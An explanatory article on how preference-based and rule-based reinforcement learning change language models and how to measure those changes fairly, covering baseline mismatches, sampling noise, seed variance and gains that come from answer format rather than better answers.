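# Evaluating language models after reinforcement learning from preferences and rules

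## How preference training and rule-based training change a model

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Developers first pretrain it by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) well across a large collection of documents, most of them from the web. They then post-train it to be an assistant that answers questions, writes code and works through problems. A growing share of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses, a scoring system gives each one a number (the reward), and an algorithm changes the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely.

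The reward usually comes from one of two sources. In preference training, it reflects judgements about which of two responses is better. In rule-based training, it comes from stated rules or a program, such as one that compares responses with an answer key. Because of how the training works, giving a model the same exam before and after is not enough to determine how either kind has changed it.

### A distribution over responses

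For a prompt $x$, a language model does not store one answer. It defines a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ for every possible response $y$, by multiplying the probabilities of the response's tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Someone who asks the same question twice draws two samples from this distribution and may get two different answers.

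Straight after pretraining, a language model assigns much of its probability to text that is not an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, starts with George W. Bush but continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through post-training, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

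Part of that difference is formatting. A chat template is the fixed pattern of text and special markers that software adds to a conversation before the model processes it. One marker opens the user's turn, another opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. Developers teach the model this pattern through instruction tuning, which is ordinary next-token training on example conversations.

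The prompt template alone can change a model's score by tens of percentage points. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model from Alibaba, on five mathematics benchmarks before any reinforcement learning. It averaged 38.2% with the bare question, 26.5% with Qwen's own mathematics template, and 0.0% with the template from DeepSeek's R1 work. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining data already contained questions joined to their answers, which would make the bare question the familiar format.

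Scores like these are usually reported as pass@1, the probability that a single sampled answer is correct, averaged over the questions. An evaluator can estimate it by sampling several answers per question and taking the fraction that are right, so 2 correct answers out of 8 give an estimate of 0.25 for that question. The average doesn't distinguish between a model that is right a quarter of the time on every question and one that is always right on a quarter of the questions and always wrong on the rest, since both score 0.25.

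### Raising the probability of rewarded responses

Reinforcement learning reshapes the distribution by trial and error. Nobody supplies a response for the model to copy. The training program samples responses from the model itself, scores them, and moves the parameters $\theta$ a small step:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make response $y$ more likely. The advantage, $A$, measures how much better $y$ was than the model's typical response to that prompt. The update makes $y$ more likely if $A$ is positive and less likely if $A$ is negative.

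A response the model never samples can never earn a reward. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this on a deliberately trivial task, producing one particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B produced it about 3.5% of the time at the start, made no progress for 40 training steps, and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. The two models also differ in size, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of starting probability, but Clay and colleagues also changed that probability directly. Models they first fine-tuned on the quotation learned quickly, while models in which they had suppressed it to nearly zero failed. Partial credit for near misses can get around the problem. With all-or-nothing rewards, which are the norm for checkable answers, the outcome depends heavily on what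 the starting model could already do.

### Preference training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was built for qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation of opportunity cost is clear and helpful. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the standard method in 2022. After the model is instruction-tuned, people choose the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers then fit a reward model to these choices. The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, $r(x, y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$.

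The fitting relies on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of winning:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Two responses with equal scores have even odds of being preferred. If the first response leads by one point, it should win about 73% of comparisons, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Because only differences enter the formula, adding ten points to every score would change nothing. A reward of 4.2 therefore has no meaning on its own, and scores from two reward models are not on a common scale.

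Reinforcement learning then raises the expected score, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, one samples responses from the model in training, divides each response's probability under that model by its probability under the reference model, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. If only two responses are possible and the reference model gives each 50%, shifting to 90% and 10% gives a divergence of 0.37, and shifting to 99% and 1% gives 0.64. The penalty rises steeply when training moves probability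 onto text that was very unlikely under the reference model. The reward model is also least trustworthy on such text, because its comparisons came from responses closer to the reference model's.

This objective has an exact solution, which is useful for seeing what the training aims at:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. The ideal trained model is the starting model with every response reweighted according to its reward. With $\beta = 1$, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds relative to another response by about 2.7. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000, so a small $\beta$ does very little to limit the effect of the reward model's mistakes.

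Direct preference optimization (DPO), published in 2023, uses the same solution to do without a separate reward model. Solving the equation for $r$ expresses the reward through the ratio of the two models' probabilities, plus a term in $Z(x)$. In a comparison between two responses to one prompt that term cancels, which leaves a loss that the training program can compute from stored pairs of a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$. Let $s(y)$ be $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of $y$ under the model in training and its probability under the reference model. The loss for one pair is then

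$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y_c) - s(y_r)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the same function as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Strictly speaking this is not reinforcement learning, because the model generates nothing while it trains, but it pursues the RLHF objective with the same data and much less machinery. The loss rewards only the gap between the two responses. Lambert describes how the probability of both can fall, the rejected one further than the chosen one. Some researchers think that the lost probability goes to responses that nobody ever compared.

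### Rule-based training

Developers don't need a reward model when a program can check the answer. Training this way is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that comes from the 2024 Tülu 3 project. DeepSeek's R1 made the method famous a few months later. One of Lambert's examples asks for the sum of all primes below 20. The model writes out its working and puts 77 in a box. An answer extractor (a short piece of pattern-matching code) pulls out the 77, and the checker compares it with the key and returns 1. It would return 0 for any other number. For a programming task, the checker runs unit tests, and the reward is usually 1 only if all of them pass. In both cases the reward depends on the result, so unsound working gets the same reward as sound working if it leads to the same answer.

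The training program needs an advantage for each response, and the most common way to get one is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same question and compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{d}$$

where $m$ is the mean of the group's $G$ rewards and $d$ is their standard deviation.

If two of eight answers to a question are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct answer gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$, so the eight advantages sum to zero. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact values depend on the convention used for the standard deviation. Dividing by seven instead of eight gives +1.62 and −0.54. If all eight answers are right,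 or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question in that round.

Liu and colleagues object to dividing by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to questions that are almost always right or almost always wrong. For a question with one success, the sizes of the eight advantages add up to about 66% of the total for a question with four successes. Without the division, they would add up to 44%. Lambert is less sure that this is a fault, since a hard question with a single success may be the most instructive one in the batch.

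Liu and colleagues' other objection, which matters more for evaluation, is that standard GRPO also divides each response's contribution by its length, so a long wrong answer gets a weaker push down per token than a short one. They argue that the formula causes some of the growth in response length during this kind of training, which many observers had read as a sign of developing reasoning. Removing both divisions stopped wrong answers from getting steadily longer.

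Rule-based training often omits the KL penalty too. Liu and colleagues reason that an answer key, unlike a reward model, does not become less accurate as the model being trained moves away from its starting point. This holds for the key itself, but less so for the software that reads the model's answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, finds that this software's errors change as the model improves.

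### What "rule-based" can mean

In the narrow sense, rule-based training uses checks such as answer keys and unit tests. Developers also write rules for conduct, such as when to refuse a dangerous request. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model receives a prompt, two responses and some principles from a written list, and selects the response that fits the principles better. Those selections then serve as comparisons for preference training. The rules are explicit, but the reward depends on how a model interprets them, so the method works like RLHF with an AI labeller. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI has trained reasoning models to refer directly to its written safety policies.

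Rubrics fall between preferences and rules. A rubric is a list of criteria, often written for one prompt. A judge model applies the criteria to a response, and software combines the results into a single reward. Lambert reprints a rubric for a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. A program could almost check one of its criteria, that the response names exactly five artefacts, but not another, that the language stimulates curiosity. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubrics extend reinforcement learning beyond checkable tasks but make it depend strongly on the quality of the judge. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which combining rubric rewards with answer-key rewards worked better than using either alone.

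A developer who says a model had "rule-based rewards" may therefore mean either an exact match with a number or another model's rating of some prose, and these two kinds of reward fail in very different ways.

### The reward is already a measurement

When the reward is 1 or 0, the average reward during training is pass@1 on the training questions, as scored by the training checker. Reinforcement learning changes the parameters in whatever way raises that score. The model can score higher by getting better at mathematics or by writing answers in the form that the extractor recognises. Gupta and Joshi write that the training optimises what the checker rewards "rather than what its designer intended".

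Preference training relies on a longer chain of substitutes than rule-based training does, because the reward model's score stands in for labellers' choices, which stand in for what users will find useful. Long, confident responses can score well without being more helpful, and researchers have measured how true quality first rises and then falls as the model's KL divergence from the original model grows. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. Here the model may do just as well on new prompts when the same reward model scores them. New prompts alone will not expose the problem if the reward model or checker used in training grades the responses, so these models need to be evaluated with a different measure of quality.

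It is also hard to attribute an effect to one kind of training, because most models of 2026 have had both. DeepSeek's R1 already went through fine-tuning on reasoning samples, a long run of RLVR, another round of fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, and a final stage that combined checkable rewards with preference reward models. Several newer recipes train specialists for different domains and then distil them into one model, which learns to match their outputs. Kimi K3 used nine specialists. If a model like that is overconfident or prone to flattery, evaluators can't tell from the released version which stage was responsible. They need the intermediate versions from between the stages. The Allen Institute for AI published these for Olmo 3, but the developers of the leading commercial models have not released even the full details of their training.

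## What the trained model is compared with

A gain is the difference between two scores, so a low score for the starting model raises it just as surely as a high score for the trained one. Write $S(M, P)$ for the score of model $M$ under a protocol $P$. The protocol covers everything about the test except the model: the questions, the prompt template, any solved examples placed before the question, the sampling settings, the token limit, the answer extractor and the number of answers per question. The gain under $P$ is

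$$G(P) = S(M_{\text{trained}}, P) - S(M_{\text{start}}, P)$$

If a paper tests the trained model under $P$ but takes the starting model's score from some other protocol $Q$, it reports

$$S(M_{\text{trained}}, P) - S(M_{\text{start}}, Q) = G(P) + \big[S(M_{\text{start}}, P) - S(M_{\text{start}}, Q)\big]$$

The bracket involves only the starting model. Training contributes nothing to it, and it can be larger than the gain itself.

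The prompt used to test the starting model can change the measured gain from reinforcement learning by tens of points. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 0.0%, 50.6% or 69.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, depending on the template, and 61.6% with four solved examples before the question. They also trained this model by reinforcement learning to produce Oat-Zero-7B, which Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured at 79.4% in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. Measured from those four starting scores, the gain is 79, 29, 10 or 18 points, respectively. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the starting model at 64.3%, which makes the gain 15 points under their protocol.

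Using one protocol for both models can still give a misleading comparison, because the protocol may suit only one of them. Liu and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately with each template. Depending on the template, its average score on five benchmarks started at 7.9%, 24.2% or 33.1%, but with a suitable set of training questions every version ended near 40%. The gains were therefore roughly 32, 16 and 7 points, even though each comparison used the same template before and after training. Liu and colleagues conclude that a mismatched template destroys an ability that training then rebuilds.

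For a fair comparison, both models should be tested with the same questions, answer extractor and sampling budget, and each should get a prompt and settings under which it works properly. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning the sampling settings separately for each model and then holding them fixed across tasks.

### Starting scores that were too low

In May 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu published an essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, about seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. They compared the score each paper reported for its starting model with the score in Qwen's official releases or in tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the papers reported much lower scores, and in quite a few the trained model did worse than the properly tested starting model.

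One of the seven was *Spurious Rewards*, which had attracted attention for raising Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points with random rewards, compared with 28.8 points with correct ones. The paper reported a starting score of about 49%, close to Liu and colleagues' result with Qwen's template and about 15 points below Hochlehnert and colleagues' figure. Chandak and colleagues suggest that low starting scores could come from the wrong prompt format, poor answer extraction, unsuitable temperatures, short token limits or a lack of solved examples.

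Chandak and colleagues' method also has a weakness. They compare a trained model's score from one protocol with a starting model's score from another, which is the same fault they criticise. A better protocol might have raised the trained models' scores too. The essay shows that the seven papers had not established the size of their gains, but it does not show that the gains were zero. Measuring the gains would require testing both models under the same protocol, so Chandak and colleagues ask for papers to release their trained models and every individual answer.

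A change in testing habits makes such mismatches easy to produce by accident. According to the RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture that accompanies Lambert's textbook, evaluators still used a mix of prompts with and without solved examples in summer 2024. By early 2025 everyone was giving only the instruction, and examples are now very rare for post-trained models. A pretrained model often needs the examples to indicate what kind of text should come next, and Qwen's official scores used them. An evaluator who follows current practice and omits examples for both models may therefore put only the starting model at a disadvantage.

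Other fields have the same problem. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites Chandak and colleagues' essay alongside a 2024 review of machine-learning methods for solving partial differential equations, in which 60 of 76 papers understated the performance of the conventional numerical methods they claimed to beat.

### Testing the models again

Hochlehnert and colleagues first measured how much scores vary for an unchanged model. They ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed (the number that starts the random generator used for sampling). Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school mathematics contest, and by up to 13 on the 40 problems of AMC 2023. Changing the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, moved scores by up to 15 points. Changing top-p, a setting that excludes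 the least likely tokens, moved them by up to 8, as did running one model on different computing clusters. Evaluation software usually mattered less, though one model scored 22.2% with one package and 17.7% with another.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested published models under one protocol, with ten seeds on the small contests and three on larger benchmarks. Many of these models start from R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's reasoning. It scored 28.7% on AIME 2024. The three Open-RS models, which were trained from it with reinforcement learning, scored between 28.9% and 31.3%, and the researchers found no significant improvement. DeepScaleR reached 37.0% and was the only one of these small models with robust gains across benchmarks.

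Models trained directly from a pretrained base improved much more. Open Reasoner Zero raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 64.6% to 83.9% on MATH-500 and from 3.3% to 19.7% on AIME 2024. It also beat Qwen's own instruction-tuned version on five of six benchmarks. The paper's general conclusion that reinforcement learning brings only modest improvements fits the models built on R1-Distill better than it fits these.

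Tu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, ran a similar check on trained models. They used one checker and prompt family, matched the sampling settings, and averaged the results over 32 answers per problem. The table gives percentages, with differences calculated before rounding.

| Trained model | Test | Reported | Standardised | Difference |
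|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 46.7 | 30.9 | +15.8 |
| Nemotron-1.5B | Minerva | 48.0 | 39.3 | +8.7 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 39.3 | 31.5 | +7.9 |
| Polaris-7B | AIME 2024 | 72.6 | 66.5 | +6.1 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 43.1 | 38.5 | +4.6 |
| Nemotron-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 48.1 | 45.6 | +2.5 |
| AceReason-14B | AIME 2025 | 67.4 | 66.0 | +1.4 |
| AceReason-14B | AIME 2024 | 78.6 | 77.3 | +1.3 |
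| Nemotron-1.5B | MATH | 91.9 | 92.0 | −0.1 |
| Nemotron-1.5B | AIME 2025 | 33.3 | 33.9 | −0.5 |
| DAPO-32B | AIME 2024 | 50.0 | 51.6 | −1.6 |
| Nemotron-1.5B | OlympiadBench | 60.2 | 64.6 | −4.3 |
| Polaris-7B | AMC 2023 | 89.0 | 93.6 | −4.6 |
| Nemotron-1.5B | AMC 2023 | 79.3 | 85.7 | −6.4 |

Open-RS3's reported score corresponds to 14 correct answers out of 30, and its standardised score to between nine and ten. Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured the same model at 29.7%, so two groups independently found that it scored close to its starting model. The two groups also got similar scores for DeepScaleR, 37.0% and 38.5%. That model still improved on its starting model, although its reported score was too high. DAPO-32B and AceReason-14B scored within two points of their published results. Nemotron-1.5B's published scores were off by more on some tests, but they were too high about as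 often as too low. Six of the seven reported scores on AIME 2024 were too high, while both on AMC 2023 were too low.

Tu and colleagues blame differences in sampling, prompt templates, dataset versions and metrics, since some papers confuse the average score with the majority-vote score. Averaging over 64 samples makes a score less variable but doesn't change its expected value. Averaging alone therefore doesn't inflate a score relative to a single attempt, although they write that it does. The sampling temperature can shift the score, and so can a developer's choice of which run to publish.

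### How large a difference has to be

With $N$ problems and one answer to each, a model whose true accuracy is $p$ gets a score with a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the one the model would get on an endless supply of similar problems. At a score of 50%, it is $\sqrt{0.25/30} \approx 0.091$, or about 9 points, for 30 problems and 2.2 points for 500. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error $\sqrt{2}$ times as large. To be significant by the usual 5% criterion, the difference must be about twice its standard error, or about 25 points when each score is based on 30 problems.

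Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this noise into two parts. Prediction noise arises because a model gives different answers to the same question. Data noise arises because the test contains these questions instead of others that would have served equally well. If $p_i$ is the chance of a correct answer to question $i$, and the evaluator samples $K$ answers to each, then

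$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{N}\left(\text{variance of the } p_i \;+\; \frac{\text{mean of } p_i(1-p_i)}{K}\right)$$

Only the second term shrinks as $K$ grows. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each of ten problems, a 50% chance on each of ten more and a 10% chance on each of the last ten. With one answer per problem, the standard error is 9.1 points. With 32 answers per problem it falls to 6.1, and more answers can't bring it below 6.0. If the model were always right on half the problems and always wrong on the rest, repeated sampling wouldn't reduce the standard error.

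Data noise matters because hardly anyone cares about those 30 problems in particular. It can also mislead on tests that are not tiny for a busy research project. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about failed training runs, describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when it grew from 36 samples to 500.

Comparing the models question by question removes much of the data noise. A hard problem tends to lower both scores, so it affects their difference less than it affects either one:

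$$\text{Var}(A - B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B)$$

Pairing a trained model's results with its starting model's results on each problem often makes the measured difference much less uncertain, because the two models are often similar. If training raised the chance of success by exactly five points on every problem, the choice of problems would add no uncertainty to the difference. Real gains vary between problems, so some of that uncertainty remains. Wang gives an example using HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and two models that score near 50%. With one answer per problem and no pairing, the smallest detectable difference is 11 points. Either pairing or averaging over many answers lowers it to 8, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Readers cannot pair results using the average scores that most papers print, because pairing requires each model's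 result on every question.

### Training the model again

The discussion so far concerns two finished models. A claim that a training method works must also account for the chance that another run of the same method might have produced a better or worse model. Adding test questions doesn't show how much runs vary. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of random rewards, treats the training run as the unit of replication in its statistical analysis, because 200 questions put to one model still test only one run.

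Researchers had met this problem before language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment in which simulated robots learned at visibly different rates when only the random seed changed. It also describes a 2021 analysis of video-game agents, in which comparisons based on five runs per game made a useless change appear beneficial more than half the time.

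Estimates of this variation differ widely in 2026 work on language models. The variation is small when scores are pooled over many problems. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compares a new training method with GRPO over three seeds and six mathematics benchmarks. The standard deviation of the average score between runs was 0.4 to 0.6 points, and the new method led by about 2 points every time. In *MLToolBench* (2026), which trains a 35-billion-parameter agent to do machine-learning tasks, the standard deviation for ordinary outcome-based training was about 1 point, and every run of the proposed method beat every one of those runs. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), three nearly identical training runs agreed to within about 2 points, while reinforcement learning raised the score by about 5.

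Small gains on small tests can disappear when training is repeated with a different seed. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares a variant called Cue-GRPO with standard GRPO on AIME problems, sampling 256 answers to each problem so that little prediction noise remains. Cue-GRPO led by 1.0 point in single-attempt accuracy in the main experiment, but trailed by 0.1 and 0.5 points with two other training seeds. The variant was designed to improve the chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts, and it led on that measure all three times. *Phantom Gains* (2026) examines models that train on their own most common answers. Accuracy rose by 4.0 points with one seed and fell by 2.8 and 1.0 points with the others.

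To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ between two methods at the 5% level, each method needs about $16\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ runs, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. With $\sigma = 5$ points, a 5-point difference takes 16 runs and a 2-point difference takes 100. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a 2-point difference takes one run, though $\sigma$ cannot be estimated from a single run. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), in which seed-to-seed variation exceeded the effect of every change to data or recipe, estimates that a 6.3-point difference takes about 11 runs and a 3.2-point difference about 40. Its models were fine-tuned on examples, so large variation between runs is not limited to reinforcement learning.

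The worst figures come from *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (Sahu and Pandey, 2026), which corrected specific mistakes of an agent that operates websites. On the hardest of three tasks, one configuration learned the right click in 5% of test situations in one training run and 86% in another. The seed explained at most a tenth of the variance on any task. On the hardest task, nearly half came from which batch of training data the agent had collected, so repeating the training on one batch with new seeds would have missed the largest source of variance. Sahu and Pandey calculate that with this much variation, a true improvement of 7.7 points would appear as a decline in a single run at least a third of the time. Most mathematics training seems far steadier, but few papers report enough runs to show it.

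### When a better prompt recovers the gain

If a prompt lets the starting model do as well as the trained one, Chandak and colleagues take this as strong evidence against a claim of better reasoning. The starting model already had the ability, and anyone could have used it without changing the parameters. Adding a few solved examples to a prompt takes almost no effort, so they argue that a method advertised as improving reasoning should at least do better than this kind of prompting.

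The case for training is that users don't write prompts with four solved examples or know which template works best with a model. A model that answers plain questions well is more useful than one that does so only when an expert writes the prompt. Prompts can also fail where training works. Sahu and Pandey call a correction in the prompt "rented", because someone must supply it again at every step, and one written into the parameters "bought". On one task, a fixed instruction produced no correct actions in about 80 attempts, even with an example of the right action. On another, the agent kept clicking after it had finished, and step-by-step hints from a stronger model fixed the problem. On a third, the agent did not follow the hints even when they contained the exact screen coordinates, and training brought the rate of correct clicks to an average of 53%.

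However, their method combined reinforcement learning with imitation of the stronger model's actions. In the task where the agent had to learn to stop, imitation alone produced the full improvement, while reinforcement learning alone produced none. This supports changing the parameters but is poor evidence for reinforcement learning in particular.

Both sides can be right because they are judging different claims. Training that replaces a carefully chosen prompt makes the model more dependable, which a developer may reasonably pay for, but it doesn't show that the model can solve problems it couldn't solve before. An evaluator can separate these effects by reporting both the gain under the ordinary prompt and the gain over the starting model's best prompt. The search for that prompt needs limits, since a prompt containing the answers would eliminate any gain. The evaluator should choose the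 prompt using separate questions and run the same search for the trained model. Liu and colleagues' 1.5B model shows how the two gains might differ. Training added roughly 32 points under the R1 template, but deleting the template added about 25 to the starting model's score, a difference of about 7.

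## Better answers or answers in the expected format

Even when both models get the same questions and a suitable prompt, an answer extractor has to find the answer in each response before the evaluator can score it, and any answer the extractor misses counts as wrong. A model can therefore score higher by giving the same answers where the extractor can find them.

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams. The question asks for a runner's average speed. Qwen2.5-7B ends its response with a sentence stating that the correct answer is B, 5 m/s. The SimpleRL-Zoo project trained Qwen2.5-7B further by reinforcement learning on mathematics, and the resulting model ends its response by putting the letter B in an answer box (a typesetting command that draws a frame around its contents). Both answers are correct,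 but an extractor that reads only the box marks Qwen2.5-7B wrong.

### Format gain and format share

Lyu measures this effect by scoring the same stored outputs twice. Let $h$ be the extractor behind the reported gain, and let $\omega$ be a fixed extractor that reads a stated answer whether it is in a box or in a sentence. Each extractor gives each model an accuracy, so there are two gains:

$$g_{\text{rep}} = \text{acc}(M_{\text{trained}}, h) - \text{acc}(M_{\text{start}}, h), \qquad g_{\text{fix}} = \text{acc}(M_{\text{trained}}, \omega) - \text{acc}(M_{\text{start}}, \omega)$$

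The format gain is the difference between them, and the format share is that difference as a fraction of the reported gain:

$$D = g_{\text{rep}} - g_{\text{fix}}, \qquad \text{format share} = \frac{D}{g_{\text{rep}}}$$

On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, training raised accuracy by 30.6 points when measured with the box-only extractor, but by only 9.8 points when the same outputs were scored with the fixed extractor. The format gain is therefore 20.8 points, and the format share is 68%.

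The fixed extractor looks for an option letter in a box, after a phrase such as "the answer is", on a line of its own, or after "option" or "choice". If it finds none, it marks the response wrong. It never drops a question, because dropping hard ones might raise a model's accuracy.

Even the 9.8-point gain is probably an overestimate. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the starting model's 500 responses, compared with 7 of the trained model's. In most of the 56, the starting model had written out the chosen option on its own line, which the fixed extractor's rules don't cover. The extractor from Qwen's mathematics evaluation code does handle that form, and with it the gain is only 1.0 point. Lyu also had language models read 80 responses from each model without knowing which model wrote them, and these readers judged both models 90% accurate. In this case, nearly all of the 30.6-point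 gain seems to come from format.

### Results for released models

Lyu's full study covers seven released pairs of models. In each pair, developers had applied rule-based training to a public base model without fine-tuning it on examples first. The models answered up to 500 questions from each of eight benchmarks, once with a prompt that asked for a boxed answer and once with one that didn't. Lyu scored the outputs with extractors copied from six public code repositories.

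The main result comes from three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics. These are ARC-Challenge, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, the last two of which contain exam questions from many subjects. Lyu kept the 46 comparisons, from four pairs of 7B models, in which a public extractor showed a clear gain and the fixed extractor could read at least half of each model's outputs, at similar rates for both models. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the fixed one. Lyu adds up the gains before dividing, so that comparisons with tiny gains can't dominate, and gets a format share of 82% (95% interval 77% to 87%).

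The gain came from a change in where the models put their answers. When the fixed extractor found an answer in a response to an out-of-domain multiple-choice question, the response contained a box 26.6% of the time for the starting models and 58.3% of the time for the trained models. The starting models mostly gave their answers in a sentence. Asking for a box lowered the format share only from 86% to 79%, because the trained models still used the box more often.

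Since Lyu wrote the fixed extractor, its rules might have produced the result. As a check, two language models read 2,720 of the responses, and a third settled their disagreements. They saw the question, the options and the response, but not the answer key or the name of the model. By their readings, the format share was 77%, though the sample is too small to establish whether this differs from 82%. Where the fixed extractor found a letter, they agreed with it 98.6% of the time. In about a tenth of all the responses, they found an answer and the fixed extractor did not, and those answers were correct more often for the trained models. No person has read the responses.

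The 82% depends heavily on which extractors are in the pool. Two that read only the box, using essentially the same rule, account for 89% of the total reported gain. Qwen's extractor, which also looks for letters in the text, gives a format share of 56% on its own comparisons. Lyu also applied the extractors that read the box first to benchmarks for which their own repositories don't use them. The study therefore shows how large a format gain can get, but it doesn't estimate the inflation in any published score. Published scores could be inflated in the same way, since at least 13 of the 17 out-of-domain multiple-choice results in a set of 18 recent releases were scored on answers extracted from generated text.

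The effect nearly disappears when training doesn't change where the model puts its answers. On Qwen2.5-32B and the DAPO model trained from it, the format share was 2.1% (interval −18.5% to 19.9%). The 32B starting model already used a box in 99% of its responses when asked for one. Before generating these outputs, Lyu had declared that a share below 40% would limit the main result to models of 7B and below. But this pair also came from a different laboratory and training recipe, so size may not be the reason. On free-form mathematics, the kind of problem the models trained on, 96% to 97% of the readable responses contained a box both before and after training. The average gain there was 9.7 points with the box-only extractors and 9.6 with the fixed extractor.

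Answer format can affect mathematics scores too. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, trained four small instruction-tuned models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Their strict scorer accepts only a number that follows four hash marks. Their lenient scorer uses that number if there is one and otherwise takes the last number in the response. In the table, the lenient scorer serves as the fixed extractor, scores are percentages, and gains are in percentage points.

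| Model | Prompt | Strict score before | Strict score after | Format gain | Lenient gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Default | 11.1 | 75.4 | 59.7 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reworded | 54.4 | 74.5 | 16.1 | 3.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | Default | 10.2 | 41.5 | 26.2 | 5.2 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | Reworded | 36.9 | 40.3 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Default | 65.6 | 85.4 | 15.8 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Default | 77.7 | 91.6 | 14.1 | −0.2 |

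Rewording the prompt removed most of the format gain for the smaller Qwen model but hardly changed its gain under lenient scoring. The lenient scorer uses the last number in a response, which isn't always the model's answer, so Chang and colleagues also had people judge responses in three settings. In all three, the gain under strict scoring was larger than the gain in answers people judged correct.

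A model usually learns the format first. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, scored Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct both strictly, requiring the answer format used in training, and leniently, without requiring it. A short training run on GSM8K raised its strict score on MATH-500 by 13 points and its lenient score by 3. In a much longer run, the strict score rose from 5.0% to 40.8%, while the lenient score rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Format therefore accounts for 25.0 of the 35.8 points gained on the strict score, and better answers for the other 10.8. By the end, 98% of responses used the expected format, so any further gain would have had to come from better answers.

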